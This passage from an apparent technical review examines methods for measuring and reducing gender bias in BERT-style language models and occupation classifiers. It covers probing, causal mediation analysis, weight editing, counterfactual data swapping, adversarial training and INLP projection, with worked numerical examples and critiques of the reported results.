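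Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the gender labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. (The paper prints this ratio inverted, but scores above 20 only make sense this way.) For the last layer of BERT-base, compression was 23.47, so the labels of 1,000 biographies would take about 43 bits to encode instead of 1,000. The probe can predict gender from that layer quickly and almost without error.

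Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar pattern in all the models they tested. Compression fell through the early layers, stayed low until near the end, and peaked in the last layer. Unlike BERT-base, BERT-large had high compression from the first layer onwards. They say that ALBERT behaved similarly but give no figures for it.

They then repeated the measurements on debiased models. Pretraining BERT-large from scratch with CDA cut compression in the last layer from 23.08 to 11.98, while adding CDA to the finished model cut it only to 20.34. Some of the larger drop may come from different random starts, because the CDA model was pretrained separately from the original. Further training with dropout raised compression slightly in BERT-base, from 23.47 to 24.63. They also judged Context-Debias, which they call Orthogonal Projection, ineffective at reducing encoded gender, although it improved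 BERT-base's CrowS-Pairs score from 58.02 to 53.44.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if gender is easier to read from it than from the same layer of an untrained network. This definition is questionable because a model that represents a biography well should retain the gender that a word like "she" indicates. They don't mention removing pronouns from the biographies. In the middle layers, gender was easier to read from the untrained network, which has learned no stereotypes and only passes along traces of the input words. High compression, meaning that gender is easy to read, therefore shows that gender information is available, but a classifier may or may not use it unfairly.

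### Neurons and attention heads

Causal mediation analysis measures how much the output changes when a researcher alters one part of the model and leaves the rest alone. Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used it in *What Changed?* to study the effects of CDA and dropout. They ran bias tests on BERT and GPT-2, but their results for neurons and attention heads come from the small version of GPT-2, which predicts the next word from the preceding text.

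They started from prompts like "The engineer said that" and computed the ratio

*y* = *P*(*she*) / *P*(*he*).

Next, they replaced *engineer* with *woman* and computed the ratio again. The total effect is the relative change in *y*. If *y* is 0.25 after *engineer* and 5 after *woman*, the total effect is 5 / 0.25 − 1 = 19. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept *engineer* in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it would have had with *woman*. If *y* rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.30 / 0.25 − 1 = 0.2.

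The average total effect was 2.87 in the original GPT-2, 2.05 after CDA and 1.86 after dropout, but only 0.12 after fine-tuning to detect toxic comments. Jeoung and Diesner take this as a sign that fine-tuning itself reduces bias, but more likely the model has partly lost its ability to predict pronouns. With a total effect of 0.12, "The woman said that" makes *she* hardly more likely, relative to *he*, than "The engineer said that" does. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The original model's effects for stereotypically male and female occupations were 3.96 and 30.23, both higher than the overall 2.87, which therefore can't be an ordinary average of the two.

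The neurons with the largest indirect effects were concentrated in the first two layers, including the layer of fixed word vectors. Debiasing and fine-tuning also changed these neurons the most. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the harmful associations may originate there. Another explanation is that these layers hold each word's identity before the model has combined it with information from other words. Changing a neuron there from its *engineer* value to its *woman* value partly changes which word the later layers receive, so it would probably have a large effect no matter where the stereotype is stored.

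The three most influential attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, were in different layers in each model. They were in the first layer (layer 0) of the original GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after CDA, and in layer 10 of the model fine-tuned on toxic comments without debiasing. The closer analysis of how these heads distribute their attention is based on two sentences about a driver and a housekeeper.

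### Editing the weights

If certain weights produce the bias, a developer could change those weights and leave the rest of the model intact. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, look for the necessary changes in the model's gradients. A gradient shows, for every weight, how a small change to it would affect the error on one prediction. Their method has these steps:

1. Hide the pronoun in a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best [blank] could."
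2. Compute one gradient with *she* as the correct answer and another with *he*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels changes that have nothing to do with gender.
3. Train a small network to predict this difference from the first gradient alone. Its encoder compresses the whole gradient into one number *h* between −1 and 1, and its decoder expands *h* into a change for every weight.
4. Add a multiple of the decoder's output to the model's weights.

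In symbols, if *G* is the first gradient and *W* the model's weights,

*h* = tanh(*Wₑ* · *G* + *bₑ*), dec(*h*) = *h* *W_d* + *b_d*, and *W*′ = *W* + α dec(*h*).

*Wₑ*, *W_d* and *b_d* each have as many numbers as the part of the model they modify, so the network they form for BERT-base has roughly 330 million weights. The encoder worked well. For BERT-base, its output *h* had a correlation of 0.957 with the gender of the hidden pronoun. The correlation was 0.713 when the test included neutral words, for which *h* should be near 0.

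To debias a model, Drechsel and Herbold tried 15 values of *h* with 16 values of α. They kept the version that best combined equal probabilities for *he* and *she* with good prediction of other words. They then ranked the methods by their StereoSet and SEAT results on seven models, including BERT-base and BERT-large but not ALBERT, and averaged the ranks, with 1 being the best possible average.

| Version | Average rank |
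|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP together | 0.88 |
| INLP | 0.67 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.60 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 |
| CDA (five models only) | 0.44 |
| GRADIEND set to favour female pronouns | 0.36 |
| GRADIEND set to favour male pronouns | 0.32 |
| Dropout (five models only) | 0.30 |
| Untreated model | 0.17 |

GRADIEND ranked highest among the single methods that change a model's weights, though its lead over CDA is tiny. INLP, which uses trained gender classifiers to find the directions to remove, ranked higher but needs an extra processing step whenever the model runs. The two versions that Drechsel and Herbold built to favour one gender also ranked as less biased than the untreated models, which is a reason for caution about the whole ranking. StereoSet and SEAT evidently don't penalise every general preference for *he* or *she*, so a good rank on them can't show that a model treats the genders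 equally.

GRADIEND also reveals little about where bias sits. It can change any weight except those in the final prediction layers, so it can succeed even if no small set of weights is responsible for the bias. Other research suggests such a set may be hard to find. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) used gradients to choose which groups of weights to update in larger, text-generating models. Updating fewer than 20% of them didn't change the bias score. That study covered several kinds of bias together, so the figure may differ for gender alone.

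Individual neurons can also have more than one function. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes "gender neurons", which respond to words like *nurse* and *guard*, from "general neurons", which contribute to gender bias but support ordinary tasks too. Switching off the general neurons would reduce bias but weaken the model's other abilities.

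Nearly all this work looks for a single contrast between male and female. A method built on one gender direction has no obvious place for a neutral category except the midpoint between the other two. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for separate feminine, masculine and neutral neurons. The researchers switch some of these neurons off and test whether the model can then rewrite a sentence in a chosen form, using a new dataset with 8,600 sentences for each of the three categories.

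### From location to cause

Researchers often check a suspected location by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains why this is weak evidence. A successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary for the behaviour, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger.

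Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that gender was easiest to detect in BERT's last layer, but Dawkins and colleagues found that projecting it out of the final sentence vector had little effect and that starting at layer 11 worked better. The best place to intervene also depended on the test. Including attention in the projection gave the lowest Strength, while starting at layer 11 without attention gave the fairest results on natural language inference. Across 76 models, the rank correlation between Strength and fairness on that task was only 0.04, so a developer couldn't have used one measure to choose the best setting for the other.

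A classifier's bias may come from outside the pretrained model. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations, gender became much harder to detect in its vectors. In many cases it was even harder to detect than in a network fine-tuned the same way from random weights. They suggest that much of the remaining bias may come from the output layer that fine-tuning adds. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't measure TPR gaps in these models. It would fit the finding that classifiers built on simple word counts have gaps about as large as those built on BERT.

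A more direct test would remove gender information from one layer in one copy of the model, make an equally large but unrelated change to the same layer in a second copy, and fine-tune both on the same biographies. If the TPR gap shrank only in the first copy, the gender information in that layer would be a likely cause of the bias. Repeating the test at other layers would show whether the location mattered.

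## What does changing the task's own data and objective achieve?

Task-aware methods are based on the assumption that a classifier learns or relearns harmful associations from the examples and labels of its task. Six out of seven surgeons in the biographies are men, so "he" helps a classifier guess *surgeon* even if BERT didn't have that stereotype before fine-tuning. A developer who accepts this assumption can edit the biographies before fine-tuning or change the fine-tuning objective.

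### Deleting the gender words

Suppose a surgeon's biography reads "Anna trained in Boston, where she met her husband and ran a clinic for women." Removing the name and pronouns leaves "trained in Boston, where met husband and ran a clinic for women". The result is ungrammatical, and most readers would still guess the surgeon is a woman.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and 11 gendered words, such as *she*, *his* and *mrs*, then retrained three kinds of classifier, all older than BERT. The TPR gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same, but some occupations still had very large gaps. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag-of-words classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for averaged word vectors, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for a recurrent neural network. Women were therefore still at the greatest disadvantage in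 occupations where they were rare.

To find out how much gender information remained, they trained further classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation couldn't reveal gender. Accuracy was 65.5% with the word record and 68.2% with the neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative words were *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*.

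Deleting a longer list of words would remove those five, but not every gender clue. So many words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete them all. They also point out that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms. Deleting the name of a surgeon's specialism would remove a gender clue, but also some of the best evidence that the person is a surgeon.

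Scrubbing only the training data may not be enough either. De-Arteaga and colleagues gave complete biographies to the network they had trained on scrubbed ones. It put more attention on "she" than a network trained on complete biographies did, although the word never appeared in its training biographies. This was possible because its word vectors had been learned from other text. BERT also learns a representation of "she" in pretraining, so a developer who scrubs the training biographies should probably scrub every new biography too.

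### Swapping them instead

Swapping keeps the gender words and adds a copy of each biography with those words swapped and the label unchanged. This balances the counts, as CDA does in pretraining. Each occupation then has as many biographies with "he" as with "she", so the classifier can't use the pronoun to predict the label.

The swap doesn't change how the biographies describe people's work. Suppose that 100 surgeons include 86 men and 14 women, and that 9 of the men and 7 of the women mention breast surgery. Breast surgery then appears in 16 of the 100 original biographies and 32 of the 200 in the enlarged set, the same share. If the classifier treats breast surgery as weaker evidence for *surgeon* than heart surgery, it will still miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

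*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) showed that names need swapping as well. An earlier method left a pronoun alone if it referred to a named person, to avoid sentences that call Tom "she". If a text described Tom as a powerful executive, both the original and the copy would keep "he", so the training text would contain the stereotype twice.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead used US Social Security records to pair 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names. An algorithm matched the names by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair *John* with *Taylor*, which both men and women use, so the swap would often leave the gender unchanged. Matching on gender alone might pair the common *James* with the rare *Sybil*, which would then appear mostly in texts that were originally about men and become a new marker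 of those texts. The researchers used name-recognition software to avoid swapping ordinary words like *rose* and *mark*.

They replaced half the documents with gender-swapped versions instead of adding copies, which keeps the word counts more natural. They tested this on older systems that give each word one vector, not on BERT. The average WEAT effect was 0.95 with names swapped and 1.39 for the best version without name swapping. Swapping names also made the clusters of male-leaning and female-leaning words 49% less pure, so it reduced some of the indirect bias that remains after a projection removes the gender direction.

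Swapping gendered words with a dictionary can still produce nonsense. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' dictionary to the biographies. The swaps changed a biography of a woman with a bachelor's and a master's degree to say that a man "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary also lacked *herself*, so a sentence about Laura teaching herself programming was changed to say that Anthony taught "herself".

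Tokpo and Calders trained a language model to write the swapped text instead:

1. Swap the gender words and names in Wikipedia text with the dictionary.
2. Use ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that someone has replaced, to find words that don't fit, and hide them.
3. Have BART, a text-generating model, fill the blanks.
4. Discard any text that a BERT classifier still assigns to the original gender.
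5. Train another BART to turn the original texts into the corrected ones. A second loss penalises output whose gender hasn't changed.

Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text more accurately. The original biographies scored 56.6. The new generator's versions scored 59.7 and those from the dictionary with names scored 59.8, so the generator was barely more fluent than that dictionary by this measure. The dictionary without names scored 72.8, probably because it produced so many mismatched names and pronouns. On a set of online comments, the generator's text scored 92.8, better than the original comments' 100.8. The generator had apparently corrected spelling and grammar as well as changing the gender, which could matter if careless writing helps predict the label.

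Scrubbing can't be used at all for some tasks. In coreference resolution, deleting *she* from "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed" removes the word the model is supposed to resolve. Swapping *she* for *he* works, because the answer is still the physician. But in "Anna thanked David because he had helped", changing only the pronoun makes Anna the natural answer while the label is still David, so the developer has to swap the names too.

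### Seven models on film reviews

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested both kinds of editing on two sizes each of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, plus DistilBERT. They fine-tuned the models to judge whether 25,000 film reviews were positive or negative, using the original reviews, reviews without gender words, or a male and a female version of every review. Each edit used one of three word lists, containing 5 pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs of common gender words, or 341 pairs.

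To measure bias, Jentzsch and Turan made every gender word in a test review male, then made every one female, and compared the two ratings:

bias(*i*) = rating(male version of *i*) − rating(female version of *i*).

Ratings run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The total bias is the average difference between the ratings for men and women, so differences towards men and towards women can cancel out. The absolute bias is the average size of these differences, whatever their direction. Three word lists, seven models and three kinds of training data give 63 results.

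Of these, 57 showed a highly significant bias. With 25,000 test reviews, though, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The largest total bias was 0.0137 and the largest absolute bias was 0.0172, both less than 2% of the rating scale. ALBERT's absolute biases were about twice as large as BERT's.

Jentzsch and Turan's results show that editing the training data had a partial effect, although they conclude that it had no considerable effect and that the bias more likely comes from the pretrained models. All five results without a significant bias come from classifiers trained on swapped reviews. If the training data made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. The averages below, calculated from their scores for reviews whose rating changed, show the effect of swapping.

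| Average over models and word lists | Original reviews | Gender words removed | Gender words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of total bias | 0.0031 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| Size of total bias, without ALBERT-large | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| Absolute bias | 0.0059 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Absolute bias, without ALBERT-large | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0045 |

Swapping reduced the classifiers' overall preference for one gender by almost two thirds, or by about a third excluding ALBERT-large, which initially had by far the strongest preference. Except in ALBERT-large, ratings of individual reviews still shifted about as much as before when the gender changed, but the shifts cancelled out more. Removing the gender words reduced the total bias of ALBERT-large and RoBERTa-base with all three word lists, but increased that of BERT-base.

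Training on swapped reviews also meant training on twice as many texts, as Jentzsch and Turan point out. Training a model on two identical copies of each review would test whether the extra training explains any of the difference. The ALBERT-base results are less reliable than the others because the classifier trained on original reviews was only 69.3% accurate, compared with at least 75.7% for those trained on edited versions.

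The scrubbed condition supports their view about pretraining. The fine-tuning data contained none of the listed gender words, yet the classifiers' ratings changed when those words appeared in the test. The associations must have come largely from pretraining, perhaps combined with what the model learned about related words during fine-tuning. This may not apply to the biographies, where the labels are closely tied to gender.

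### Predicting gender words during fine-tuning

*Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) edits the training sentences during fine-tuning. It hides the gender words in each sentence, has the model fill the blanks, and trains the classifier to give the new sentence the original label. For example, "He is at 22 a powerful actor" might become "She is at 22 a powerful actress" and should still count as positive. The method needs a list of gender words, but no extra text and no record of anyone's gender.

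The training objective combines the two steps:

L = α L_perturb + (1 − α) L_fine-tuning, with α = 0.7.

L_perturb is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, so it is smallest when the model restores the original word. L_fine-tuning is the loss for predicting the label. Suppose the model gives the hidden *he* a probability of 0.5 and the correct label 0.9. The joint loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 0.105 = 0.52. If the probability of *he* rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. This is a problem because most of the objective rewards predicting gender from context, which is how the model learned stereotypes in pretraining.

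Any debiasing has to come from the sentences in which the model's guess changes the gender. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues checked 300 examples. The model chose a neutral word in 46% and a word of the opposite gender in 17%, but restored the original word in 29% and chose another word of the same gender in 7%. They argue that training continues on the examples where the gender stayed the same because the classifier often misclassifies them. But correcting a misclassification teaches the model about the task and needn't weaken any link with gender.

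The Gender-tuning experiments fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and QNLI (whether a passage answers a question), then measured SEAT effects. Each pair of figures gives the effect size after ordinary fine-tuning, then after Gender-tuning.

| SEAT test | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, names | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.009 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.02 |
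| Career and family, general words | 0.01 → 0.16 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.04 |
| Mathematics and arts, names | 1.15 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.16 |
| Mathematics and arts, general words | 0.21 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.08 | 0.58 → 0.08 |
| Science and arts, names | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.52 → 0.04 |
| Science and arts, general words | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.21 |
| Reported average | 0.291 → 0.176 | 0.181 → 0.096 | 0.365 → 0.091 |

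The averages improved on all three tasks, but the improvement on SST-2 comes entirely from the mathematics and arts test with names. Without that test, the SST-2 average rises from 0.11 to 0.15. CoLA improved on the three tests with general words but not on the three with names. The paper also prints the first CoLA figure as 0.09, which would mean no change on that test. Only QNLI improved broadly, with five of the six effects falling.

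Even there, hiding gender words in particular may not explain most of the gain. As a control, Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues hid a random 5% of each sentence's tokens instead. On QNLI, this lowered the average to 0.178, a drop about two thirds as large as Gender-tuning's. On SST-2 and CoLA, random hiding raised the average, so the control's results are also inconsistent.

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues didn't test whether the classifiers' predictions treat men and women alike. A task-aware method is supposed to act on those predictions, which SEAT doesn't measure.

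### Features that predict the label for both genders

Causal-Debias, by Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Debias*, starts from the idea that only some parts of a text determine its label. They call these parts causal and the rest non-causal. In a film review, *good* and *bad* are causal and *he* is not. In coreference resolution, it may be the other way round, because the pronoun is essential and the adjectives may be irrelevant. The method tries to make the classifier rely on features that predict the label equally well for both genders:

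1. Take the task's sentences that contain gender words or stereotyped words, and add gender-swapped copies with the same label.
2. For each sentence, find the most similar ones among 183,060 sentences from the text collections used for Sent-Debias, and add those too.
3. Fine-tune the model on all of this with an extra loss that penalises unequal errors between the genders.

If *Rₙ* is the error on the sentences for gender *n*, the objective is

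L = L_prediction + τ L_invariant, where L_invariant = mean of *Rₙ* + variance of *Rₙ*.

The number τ sets the weight of the extra loss. If the error is 0.2 on male sentences and 0.6 on female ones, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.04, so the extra loss, their sum, is 0.44. If both errors are 0.4, the extra loss is 0.40. Training therefore lowers the extra loss by making the errors more equal as well as by reducing them.

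Whoever writes the list of words to swap decides in advance which features count as causal; the method doesn't discover them. A classifier could satisfy the objective on the swapped biographies and still rely on a specialism that is more common among men, because the swap leaves the specialism in both copies.

The second step can also mislabel sentences. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a review saying that someone "hasn't lost his touch" is matched with a sentence about an intelligent and passionate man, and both are labelled positive. But two sentences can have similar topics and express opposite opinions, and giving them the same label would train the classifier on an error.

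Zhou and colleagues report average SEAT effects over five runs. Each pair of figures compares ordinary fine-tuning with Causal-Debias.

| Model | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.29 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.37 → 0.15 |
| ALBERT-large | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.06 |

Causal-Debias's reductions are consistent across nine combinations of model and task, which is stronger evidence than there is for Gender-tuning. But Zhou and colleagues don't report the six separate effects behind each average, so readers can't tell whether a single test accounts for an average, as one does for Gender-tuning on SST-2. Causal-Debias also doesn't clearly beat Gender-tuning on BERT. Its average is lower on SST-2 (0.11 against 0.176) but higher on CoLA (0.11 against 0.096) and QNLI (0.15 against 0.091).

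They also measured CrowS-Pairs after fine-tuning BERT on SST-2. The gender score was 53.18 with ordinary fine-tuning and 48.94 with Causal-Debias, a difference of about 11 of the 262 gender pairs. Both scores are within the six-point margin of error around 50. As with Gender-tuning, they report no test of whether the classifier's decisions differ by gender.

When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method, the outside sentences proved to contribute most to the lower SEAT scores, more than the causal objective. On SST-2, the version without the outside sentences kept the swapped copies and the extra loss but had the worst SEAT score of all, worse than the version with only the swapped copies. The extra loss mainly protected accuracy from the noise that the outside sentences introduced.

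Other methods try to debias both before and during the task, or to look beyond a fixed word list. *Biases Mitigation and Expressiveness Preservation in Language Models* describes a two-stage method. The first stage debiases the model by training a small set of added vectors, called a prefix, instead of all its weights. The second uses causal interventions during the task to try to make predictions the same across demographic groups.

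Li, Du and colleagues (2024) present a method called *Data-Debias* in *Data-Centric Explainable Debiasing for Improving Fairness in Pre-trained Language Models*. The developer searches for implicit bias words over several rounds, then uses those from the last round for debiasing. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on three classification tasks. In the biographies, such a search might find specialisms that are more common among women, but the developer would still have to decide whether a classifier should ignore them.

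## Can a classifier be trained so that gender cannot be read from its representations?

Editing biographies word by word requires someone to decide which words reveal gender. Adversarial training and the projection methods INLP, R-LACE and LEACE leave the text unchanged and try to remove gender from the vector that represents it. The rationale is that a classifier can't use gender if nobody can recover it from that vector. This holds if no possible method can recover gender, because the vector is the only input to the output layer that chooses between *surgeon* and *nurse*. In practice, developers test only one or two kinds of gender classifier. They also usually want equal true positive rates for women and men, which removing gender from the vector doesn't guarantee.

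### Training against a gender classifier

Adversarial training involves three networks. The encoder *h*, which could be BERT, turns a biography *x* into a vector *h*(*x*). The task head *c* predicts the occupation *y* from this vector, and the adversary *a* predicts the person's gender *z* from the same vector. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the vector.
2. The task head predicts the occupation, the adversary predicts the gender, and the program computes the loss for each prediction.
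3. The task head and the adversary each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the occupation loss and raise the gender loss.

The objective is therefore a contest, minimised over *h* and *c* and maximised over *a*:

min over *h*, *c*; max over *a*: *L*(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − λ *L*(*a*(*h*(*x*)), *z*).

Suppose λ is 1, the task head gives the right occupation a probability of 0.9, and the adversary gives the right gender 0.95. The occupation loss is 0.105 and the gender loss is 0.051, so the objective is 0.105 − 0.051 = 0.054. If the encoder changes the vector so that the adversary can only guess, the gender loss rises to 0.693. Even if the probability of the right occupation drops to 0.8, the objective falls to 0.223 − 0.693 = −0.470. Minimizing the objective can therefore trade some occupation accuracy for hiding gender, and λ controls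 how much.

Most implementations use gradient reversal, which adds a layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ as it flows back to the encoder. The adversary therefore learns to detect gender while the encoder learns to make it harder to detect, all in one ordinary training run.

### The adversary's score can mislead

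Even when an adversary's accuracy has dropped to 50%, a new classifier may still be able to read gender from the encoder's vectors. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this by freezing the trained encoder and training a new classifier, called a probe, on its vectors. The encoder was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and the texts were tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Within each class, half of the tweets came from each demographic group, so the probe's chance accuracy was 50%.

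On the first task, the adversary predicted the author's race (inferred from dialect and location) with 49.0% accuracy, but a newly trained probe with the same design reached 56.0%. On the second task, the probe predicted gender with 60.1% accuracy without adversarial training and 58.5% with it. Adversarial training therefore removed less than a fifth of the readable gender information, although the adversary's own accuracy was around 50%.

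Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries brought the gender probe's accuracy to within 4.1 points of chance, but no setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the information. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task at all. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers to check the result with a separately trained probe, preferably on new data.

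Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned the probe's findings in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments, but not the one on race, and then applied the trained probe to other collections of text. The table gives the probe's accuracy in predicting gender.

| Test texts | Without adversary | With adversary |
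|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets from the same dataset | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another collection of tweets | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 48.3 |

The probe worked on tweets it hadn't seen from the same dataset, but was close to chance almost everywhere else. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it had learned accidental patterns in one sample, which wouldn't bias decisions about new texts. In their test, 28 people couldn't reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written the tweets that the probe had classified most confidently.

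The probe failed on new texts even when the classifier was trained without an adversary, so these experiments can't show whether adversarial training removes a real gender signal. They also don't show that the new texts' vectors contain no gender information. A probe trained on hotel reviews might detect signs of gender that a probe trained on tweets misses.

Biographies are a better test because they are full of explicit gender words. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations from biographies, with and without an adversary. By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy at predicting gender was close to chance. New classifiers trained on the vectors still predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for BERT fine-tuned without an adversary. The TPR gap didn't shrink either. An accidental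 pattern is unlikely to explain 99% accuracy on texts that contain "she" and "he", so Elazar and Goldberg's warning holds for BERT.

Adversarial training can also be hard to run. *BLIND* (2022) used it as an early baseline but reports that it was too unstable to be practical.

### Several adversaries that look for different things

Adding adversaries helps little if they all learn to look for the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a loss that pushes them apart:

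*L*_diff = λ_diff Σ ‖*Hᵢ*ᵀ*Hⱼ*‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries *i* and *j*.

*Hᵢ* holds the vectors that adversary *i* computes before making its prediction. The loss is 0 when the adversaries' vectors are orthogonal, so each adversary has to detect the attribute in a different way, and the encoder must hide the attribute from all of them.

They tested this on tweets with race labels, using a frozen DeepMoji encoder instead of BERT, with two trainable layers on top. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class resembled African American English and 80% in the other resembled Standard American English. The test data had equal numbers of each. The last column shows how accurately a linear classifier could predict race from the final hidden layer.

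| Training | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap, points | Race accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 85.6 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 84.3 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 85.3 |
| Dissimilar adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 84.5 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. The standard deviation of the TPR gap was 3.8 points with one adversary and 1.8 with dissimilar adversaries, so the extra loss made the results more consistent as well as fairer. Accuracy rose, probably because dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the test data, so relying on dialect caused errors. If the test data had been as skewed as the training data, the adversaries might have lowered accuracy.

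The gap fell by almost three quarters even though race remained about as easy to predict from the hidden layer as before. The adversaries must have changed how the classifier used the information rather than removing it, which is useful but isn't what the method is meant to do. Race did become harder to predict from the output scores, with accuracy falling from 70.1% to 61.1%.

### Removing one direction after another

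INLP avoids the contest by leaving the encoder unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear gender classifier on the finished vectors. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the vector *x* by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is *w* · *x*. The vectors for which this score is 0 form the null space of *w*, and INLP projects every vector onto it:

*P* = *I* − *w w*ᵀ / (*w*ᵀ*w*), and *x*′ = *Px*.

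*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. After the projection, the classifier gives every biography the same score. A new classifier may still be able to predict gender from the remaining directions, so INLP trains one on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the more common gender.

As an example, take a biography with the vector (2, 1, 5) and a first gender classifier with the weights (3, 4, 0):

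1. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 10, and *w*ᵀ*w* is 25. INLP subtracts 10/25 of the weights, (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5).
2. A second classifier, trained on the projected vectors, has the weights (4, −3, 5). Its score is 30 and its *w*ᵀ*w* is 50, so INLP subtracts 0.6 of these weights, (2.4, −1.8, 3), which leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 2).

Both classifiers now give a score of 0, but the vectors can vary in only one direction instead of three. BERT's vectors are larger, with 768 numbers each, but Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on them. On the biographies, the root-mean-square TPR gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

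Learning the directions from data has an advantage over choosing word pairs by hand. On older word vectors, removing ten directions defined by pairs such as *she* and *he* still let a linear classifier identify a word's gender leaning with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions found by INLP instead lowered accuracy to 54.4%.

INLP may remove far more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces INLP's repeated projections with a single one based on the average vector of each group. On word vectors, the single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but INLP gave better WEAT scores.

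A more serious objection is that the directions INLP finds may not represent gender alone. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a gender classifier can rely partly on occupation even when the vectors contain a separate gender feature that is enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because training favors a wider margin between the two groups, and using occupation as well can widen it.

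For example, suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A fair occupation classifier uses only the first number. Since most surgeons are men, the gender classifier learns the weights (−1, 2) instead of the correct (0, 1). Projecting out this direction changes a male surgeon from (1, −3) to (−0.4, −0.2) and a female nurse from (−1, 3) to (0.4, 0.2). The fair classifier now labels the man a nurse and the woman a surgeon. Refitting the occupation classifier can't fully repair this, because the projection has mixed the two features.

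In experiments on natural language inference, tweets and synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues also found that INLP removes more useful information as the task and the unwanted attribute become more closely linked. In the worst cases, the task classifier did no better than chance. BERT's accuracy on the biographies did not fall that far, but it dropped by more than five points, which fits their explanation.

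### R-LACE and LEACE need only one direction

R-LACE, the method of Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, is a contest like adversarial training, but the opponent of the gender classifier can only project the vectors. For a gender classifier with weights θ and a projection *P* that removes *k* directions, the objective is

min over θ; max over *P*: Σ *L*(θᵀ*Px*, *z*).

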